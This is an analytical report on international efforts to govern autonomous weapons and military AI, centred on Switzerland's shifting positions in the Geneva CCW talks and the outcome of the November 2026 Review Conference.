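| Regulating behaviour | States agree how an autonomous ship must act near other ships | An update can change behaviour quickly, and some uses are invisible from outside |
| Restricting computing power | States control who gets advanced chips | Trained models spread easily and need less hardware to run |
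| Keeping "glass box" records | Each weapon stores a secure record of its sensor data and its operators' commands, which investigators can request after a suspected violation | It helps only after the event, and states must agree to hand over the records |

The glass box is the most suitable option if the aim is to preserve human control, because it records whether a person actually chose the target. In a more detailed version of the proposal, the state would keep the full record, and the box would store only a time stamp and a "hash", a short code calculated from the record. If the state later altered the record, its hash would no longer match the stored one. This would not help if the state refused to cooperate during a war.

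Distrust makes each of these methods harder to agree on. A state that is open enough to prove its compliance may also show a rival where to attack. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too. They conclude that fear of retaliation in kind matters more than whether an agreement is legally binding. One side imposes export controls on the other and offers no restraint in return. These controls may slow China down but give it little reason to accept limits of its own.

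Anticipatory arms control, one of Kunertova's research subjects, means agreeing on limits to a technology before armed forces come to depend on it. Altmann and Sauer used the term "preventive arms control" for much the same idea, and in 2017 urged states to act while there was no clear division between haves and have-nots. States have succeeded at this before, for example in keeping nuclear weapons off the seabed. But states that set rules early can fail to foresee how a weapon will be used. Before the First World War, they banned only poison gas delivered by projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without technically breaking the rule.

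Altmann and Sauer wanted a complete, legally binding ban on deploying and using autonomous weapons. Its simplicity is an advantage, because complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow some uses. But a weapon that can reach its target through jamming is very useful to an army at war, and the more armies rely on such weapons, the less willing they will be to give them up. Altmann and Sauer also considered a narrower deal, in which the leading powers would keep swarms apart and put nuclear weapons off limits as targets. They thought states would reject this deal because they would lose too much military capability, but that objection applies even more strongly to a complete ban.

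### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command systems warn leaders of an attack, help them decide and carry their orders to the forces. Limits on AI in these systems look desirable to almost everyone, since no government wants to lose control of its own arsenal. According to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at their November 2024 meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement was not a treaty and set up no inspections, and Biden has since left office.

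Inspections would be very difficult in any case. Lamberth and Scharre's example of a military use of AI that an adversary probably could not observe is nuclear command. The Lima statement therefore depends on each side's fairly strong interest in keeping its own promise and on its weak trust in the other side.

The wording also covers only the final decision. An AI system could still sort the warning data or recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have little other information. Bieri and Dickow's point about operators who depend on an assistance system for their picture of events applies here, with much higher stakes. In the Cold War false alarms, people had the time and independent information to doubt the warnings, and a promise of human control is much less meaningful without that time and information.

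### A neutral laboratory in Switzerland

In March 2019, Fischer and the Center's director, Wenger, proposed a politically neutral international hub for basic AI research, hosted by Switzerland and devoted to peaceful uses. It would be one part of a wider system of AI governance. They feared that states racing for advantage would put immature AI into use and cause accidents.

The hub would bring leading researchers from around the world to work on basic questions, including alternatives to deep learning. Its staff would study the technical and social risks of AI, help to develop norms and best practices, and train master's and doctoral students who would take their knowledge elsewhere. Fischer and Wenger also thought it might open branches in other regions for particular projects.

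The hub would be open to all states, though a "coalition of the willing" would probably start it. The founders would have to come from several regions, or other states would see the hub as one bloc's attempt to gain an advantage. Members would contribute according to their means, partly in kind if they wished, and would share the results and the computing infrastructure.

Fischer and Wenger used CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as one model for the hub, and stressed Switzerland's efforts to keep military research out of CERN. Their model for the hub's relations with the UN was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous body that reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The IAEA also inspects nuclear facilities, but they did not propose inspectors for the hub.

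The hub could have influenced researchers and norms, but it could not have restrained armies or companies. Publishing good safety research would have helped even states that did not join. A shared laboratory might also have built contacts between American and Chinese scientists that would be useful when diplomats were not talking. But the countries furthest ahead in AI would have needed its infrastructure least, and Fischer and Wenger did not explain how to persuade them to join.

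An open hub would also raise two concerns from Fischer's own brief of a year earlier. She had noted that China's AI programme benefited from openly published research, and had asked Switzerland to consider how training foreign specialists might add to other countries' military resources. Banning military research inside the laboratory would not prevent a member state from using the laboratory's results in weapons, because basic AI research is dual-use.

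In June 2019, Diplomatic Courier brought a shorter version of the proposal to an international readership as *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research*. Wenger and Fischer (2021) returned to governance in an academic article, *Artificial Intelligence, Forward‐Looking Governance and the Future of Security*. They recommended that scholars of AI and security borrow from science and technology studies, the field that examines how technology and society shape each other. They used Switzerland as their example to show what traditional approaches might overlook.

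A much smaller neutral laboratory did open, under private leadership and without member states. Swissinfo's *A ‘neutral’ hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps* describes Lab42, which the neuroscientist Pascal Kaufmann set up in Davos in July 2022 with about a dozen researchers and money from donors, including cantons and banks. Lab42 ran competitions based on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, in the hope of finding approaches that large companies had missed. The best AI tools could then solve about 20 per cent of the puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with more computing power.

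Fischer told Swissinfo that she still considered Switzerland a credible host for international AI research and governance. She added that competition had made cooperation increasingly difficult, citing the American chip controls. Cost has also become an obstacle. Lamberth and Scharre noted that by 2023 the price of training the largest models was shutting out academic researchers. The EU has also compared its own, far larger plan to CERN. Swissinfo puts the planned investment, which includes huge AI data centres, at €200 billion. Switzerland has no automatic part in the plan because it is not an EU member.

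The Swiss government now describes the whole country as an AI hub. About Switzerland's *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026) bases this description on the country's universities, its supercomputing and Geneva's international organisations, which is quite different from a laboratory that states own jointly. Switzerland will also host an AI summit in Geneva in 2027. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) advises against trying to turn the summit into a universal treaty process, and describes the country's strength as "trusted convening" rather than scale.

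## Switzerland's position in the Geneva talks

Switzerland opposed a ban on autonomous weapons at the first GGE session in November 2017. By May 2024 it wanted an international instrument that would prohibit some of them and regulate the rest. In November 2026 a Swiss ambassador chaired the conference that had to decide whether to negotiate such an instrument. It is not established whether any of the Center's analysts has commented publicly on these government positions.

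### The compliance-based approach of 2017

Switzerland submitted two working papers at the 2017 session, and both appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. It wrote one with the Netherlands, on weapons reviews. In the other, which it submitted alone, it proposed a "compliance-based" approach to autonomous weapons.

Switzerland's approach started from existing law. States would have to develop and use these weapons in compliance with international law and, in war, particularly with international humanitarian law. The test for each weapon is whether people can use it while meeting the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

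This sets requirements for both the machine and its user. If a commander relies on software to tell a tank from a bus, the software has to do that reliably where the commander uses it. The commander still has to judge proportionality and know the weapon well enough to predict what it will do. A weapon could fail the test because it works badly or because nobody can foresee its behaviour.

Starting from the law had a practical advantage in 2017, because IHL applies to a weapon however it is defined, while a ban needs a definition and delegations could not agree on one. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 5 No. 4*, Argentina wanted a precise definition, Sweden warned that a technical one would be hard to write for dual-use technology, and Israel thought it was too early for any. The Netherlands proposed to cover weapons that select and engage targets matching predefined criteria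 without human intervention, once a person has decided to deploy them (ICT4Peace, 2025). The Dutch peace organisation PAX warned in *Keeping Control* (2021) that European governments defined the weapons in different ways and could easily misread each other's positions.

The Federal Council rejected a ban the same year. According to the Swiss foreign policy think tank foraus, the Council called a ban "premature" because it might also rule out useful systems, such as weapons that reduce harm to civilians. Eurasia Review's *Killer Robots* adds that the government first wanted to clarify which kinds of autonomy were desirable, acceptable or unacceptable. At least 28 countries were calling for a complete ban when foraus wrote.

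Switzerland objected to the timing and breadth of a ban on autonomous weapons but left room for new rules. In 2018 Swissinfo described it as sceptical of a preventive ban "at this stage" but willing to support regulation if necessary. Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said Switzerland had no intention of developing or acquiring such weapons.

### How Switzerland reviews a new weapon

Under the compliance-based approach, much depends on whether someone checks a weapon before soldiers use it. The Federal Council described the Swiss procedure in an August 2020 report on IHL, which Konstandakis, in *Switzerland, Voluntary Report on Implementation of IHL*, presents as a teaching case. The review has three steps:

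1. Before anyone designs the weapon, the authority identifies the relevant rules of international law, decides how to do the assessment and sets the requirements that the weapon must meet.
2. Before development or purchase, it assesses whether the army can use the weapon lawfully, and draws up regulations and plans for operations and training.
3. Before the weapon reaches the troops, it checks that those regulations, plans and training are good enough to ensure lawful use.

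The Swiss review procedure is sensible for autonomous weapons because it covers how soldiers will use a weapon as well as the hardware. One weakness is that a software update can change how a weapon behaves after the weapon has passed all three steps, so the authority would need to repeat at least part of the review. Another is that a Swiss review binds only Switzerland. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Conventional weapons* page mentions Swiss support for standard methods and test protocols, which might help other countries do reviews of similar quality if governments can agree on them.

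In the 2020 report, the Federal Council had "no doubt" that IHL applies to weapons with more autonomous components. It thought the difficulty was working out how armed forces could use them in compliance with IHL.

### The joint submission of 2022

By March 2022 Switzerland was asking for more than compliance. In the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Intervention by Switzerland on behalf of 23 States on joint submission* (2022), the Swiss delegation introduced a paper to the GGE on behalf of 23 states, including Austria, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. The states expressed "deep disappointment" that the GGE had failed to agree on recommendations in 2021 and called for "adequate rules and limits".

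They began with weapons that nobody can use in accordance with IHL, which they considered "de facto already prohibited". They also wanted to work towards prohibiting weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements. A weapon that selected and engaged targets without any human control would be unlawful in their view, and ethically questionable because of human dignity. For other autonomous weapons they suggested limits on:

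- the type of target
- the duration, geographical scope and scale of use
- the interaction between people and the machine, so that someone can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time

They also wanted clear procedures to ensure that operators have the information and authority to control the weapon.

The change since 2017 is clearest in what they wrote about weapons reviews. They called reviews valuable but "not sufficient to deal with all issues" that autonomous weapons raise. They also said that voluntary measures, such as sharing good practice, could build confidence but could not replace international rules.

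Many other states were moving towards a similar position. In a 2022 working paper, a group of states proposed a "two-tier approach" (UNODA, 2022). They agreed that weapons incapable of complying with international humanitarian law were de facto prohibited, and wanted further work to put this commitment into practice at national level.

### What Switzerland would prohibit and regulate

The Federal Department of Foreign Affairs set out Switzerland's position most fully in *Views of Switzerland on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which the government sent to the UN Secretary-General on 24 May 2024. The General Assembly had asked for states' views in resolution 78/241, of which Switzerland was a lead sponsor.

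Switzerland defined autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can identify targets, select them and apply force to them without direct human intervention. It saw "strong value" in the two-tier approach and wanted it at the centre of any instrument. It would prohibit systems

- that cannot perform their functions reliably or predictably enough, in line with the intent of the operator or commander, or that could function outside their defined parameters
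- whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires, for example because it is impossible to restrict the extent and timing of the force sufficiently
- that nobody can otherwise use in accordance with international law, in particular IHL and human rights law

It would regulate weapons that people can, in principle, use lawfully. The regulations would reduce risk by

- obliging states to uphold human control
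- limiting the weapon's parameters
- limiting where and in what circumstances states deploy it

Switzerland held that people can exercise control at any stage of a weapon's life, but above all when choosing and attacking targets. It asked for a "sufficient degree" and type of control, but gave no figures for area or time and did not require a person to approve each attack.

These prohibitions largely cover only what IHL already forbids, as the 23 states had more or less conceded in 2022. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that watches over IHL, gives a good reason for writing specific rules anyway. Its October 2025 position paper holds that existing law already imposes strict constraints on autonomous weapons and prohibits some types altogether, but it still calls on states to spell out the specific conditions and limits so that developers and users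 know what they have to do (ICRC, 2025). Engineers can do little with the principle of distinction, so they need requirements they can build into a weapon, such as having it switch itself off after 20 minutes.

The ICRC and Switzerland therefore agree on the law and on the need to make it more specific, but Switzerland asks for less. The ICRC's president and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had jointly called for a legally binding instrument by 2026. Switzerland's submission "takes note" of that call, which commits the country to nothing. It supported negotiating "an international instrument" and developing international law further, but did not expressly demand a treaty. It also did not propose to prohibit weapons that target people as such, which leaves unanswered the objection that killing a lawful combatant by algorithm violates human dignity.

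### A loitering munition under both tests

A hypothetical loitering munition illustrates what the two Swiss positions mean in practice. It circles over an area and compares the heat and shape of each vehicle below with a stored profile of an enemy tank. When it finds a match, it dives without anyone approving the attack. Its software recognises 90 per cent of tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a tank.

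Over a desert containing only ten tanks, the weapon would match nine of them. Over farmland with the same ten tanks and 500 civilian tractors, lorries and cars, the same software would match nine tanks and five civilian vehicles, so more than a third of its matches would be wrong. Testing the weapon alone therefore cannot establish whether an attack is lawful.

| Setting | Compliance-based approach, 2017 | Criteria of 2024 |
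|---|---|---|
| Four square kilometres of desert for 20 minutes, after scouts find no civilians | Probably lawful | Allowed, if the state meets its duties on human control and limits |
| The same desert for 12 hours | Doubtful, because civilians may arrive after the scouts leave | Rules on duration could forbid it unless someone keeps watching and can call off the attack |
| 400 square kilometres of farmland for 20 minutes | Probably unlawful, because the commander cannot know which vehicles are there | Rules on area and deployment could forbid it in advance |
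| A town with buses and ambulances | Unlawful on these error rates | Unlawful, and rules on deployment could forbid it in advance |
| Any setting, with a munition that has no working limit on area or time | Depends on whether any lawful use remains | Prohibited if nobody can restrict the force as IHL requires |

The two tests mostly lead to the same answers, since both rest on IHL, but they differ in who decides and when. Under the 2017 approach, a reviewer and then a commander must work out the answer from general principles, perhaps in a hurry. An instrument based on the 2024 criteria could set maximum areas and times beforehand, and would rule out the use of some munitions altogether.

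If the munition relies on satellite navigation to stay inside its area, an enemy could send it over a village by jamming the signal. It might then count as a system that "could function outside of its defined parameters", which Switzerland would prohibit. Read strictly, this wording could cover almost any weapon that can malfunction, so negotiators would have to specify how likely a failure must be for the ban to apply.

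Keeping civilians out of the area is not enough, because IHL also forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered, and a heat profile does not show a white flag. A short flight makes such an attack less likely, but only a person or a much better sensor could notice the surrender.

Current practice is closest to the desert case. The ICRC (2026) reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that states are loosening these limits on targets and locations, and that swarms and AI in targeting add to the danger.

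### Who answers for a machine's crimes

The foraus article contains the sharpest criticism of the 2017 position. According to the article, IHL does not cover a "killer robot gone rogue" that commits war crimes, because IHL dates from a time when AI was science fiction. If no human can override a weapon after activating it, both individual criminal responsibility and state accountability may have gaps. Telling states to comply with existing law would then be little use, because there might be nobody to punish under it.

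The objection is stronger for individuals than for states. A criminal conviction usually requires proof of intent or at least recklessness, and a soldier who launched a weapon that had passed every test may have acted with neither. States have already accepted responsibility for the weapons they deploy, though it may still be hard to prove what happened inside the software.

Switzerland wants to prevent a gap in responsibility. In 2024 it argued that people must ensure that any weapon is used lawfully, and that they need a certain degree of control over the weapon to be responsible for the decision to use it. If a commander has set the area, the time and the type of target, a court can examine those choices. This approach works for reckless use, but less well when a weapon that everyone handled properly has an unforeseeable fault. For such cases, foraus proposed a mechanism that would make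 states respond to any damage, whatever the circumstances. Unfortunately, the Swiss submission contains no such mechanism, even though a duty to pay compensation would not require anyone to prove intent.

### The case for a ban

Campaigners want to go further than either Swiss position. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2017) published an English text on Swiss parliamentary motion 17.3214, which sought an international ban on weapons that make life-and-death decisions fully autonomously. Remotely piloted drones would remain legal, as would vehicles that steer themselves but cannot fire on their own.

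A ban limited to systems that make decisions on life and death would partly address the Federal Council's fear of banning useful systems, since it would leave many helpful kinds of autonomy untouched. But a ship's gun that protects people by shooting down missiles without waiting for an order might still be banned, depending on how one reads "decisions on life and death". In 2024 Switzerland still maintained that autonomy could better protect civilians in specific applications and under certain conditions.

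Foraus thought the consequences of a malfunction clearly outweighed such benefits, and quoted the computer scientist Noel Sharkey on a robot that might blow up a school because a sniper was on the roof. The example shows how bad a failure could be, but not how often one would happen or how the machine would compare with frightened soldiers. The article's better argument is that states will deploy these weapons once they have developed them, so rules have to come first.

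The campaigners have been proved largely right about timing. The text on the motion anticipated formal negotiations in 2018, and they had still not begun eight years later. A government could reasonably call a ban premature in 2017, but waiting has made one harder to accept for some armies, such as those fighting in Ukraine, because they now have more to give up.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

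The GGE agreed on a text in early September 2026 (Arab News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Diemer (2026) called it a first success in *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, thought the United States and Russia had heavily watered down the text.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with it. Julien Thöni, Switzerland's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, chaired the conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). By midweek, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had reported that a large majority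 of the 128 parties favoured binding rules.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed in the closed meetings. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

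Løvold relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors, but other reports describe the same result. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, likewise attributed the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia. The Lausanne law professor Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, passed on to students a Swissinfo report that named the United States among the opponents of a binding mandate.

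In a statement carried by Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward in humanitarian disarmament and argued that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions. Switzerland and Peru had worked closely to bring the two sides to a compromise. The ministry acknowledged that most states had wanted a binding mandate, that the need for consensus had made this impossible for now, and that the main work still lay ahead. States will settle the instrument's legal form at the end of the talks.

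But the left-wing Swiss weekly WOZ called the result devastating in *Killerroboter* (2026), and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but also a glass half full or half empty.

The Swiss view has some merit. The new mandate is to produce an instrument within two years, whereas the previous one was to formulate elements of it. But Switzerland was partly judging its own work, and the text falls short of what it had asked for in 2024, which was an instrument centred on prohibitions and regulations. The mandate no longer mentions prohibitions, and a chair who needs Russia and the United States to agree is badly placed to insist on them.

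The result makes Switzerland's choice of forum harder to defend. In 2024 it wrote that no other multilateral forum seemed better placed than the CCW. In 2022, however, it had joined 22 other states in warning that the CCW would remain viable only if it produced a substantive outcome that matched the urgency of the problem. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would now have to look elsewhere. Switzerland has already joined treaties negotiated outside the CCW, on landmines and cluster munitions, and had destroyed its own cluster munitions by August 2018. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could contain the prohibitions dropped from the Geneva text, but Russia and the United States would probably not sign it.
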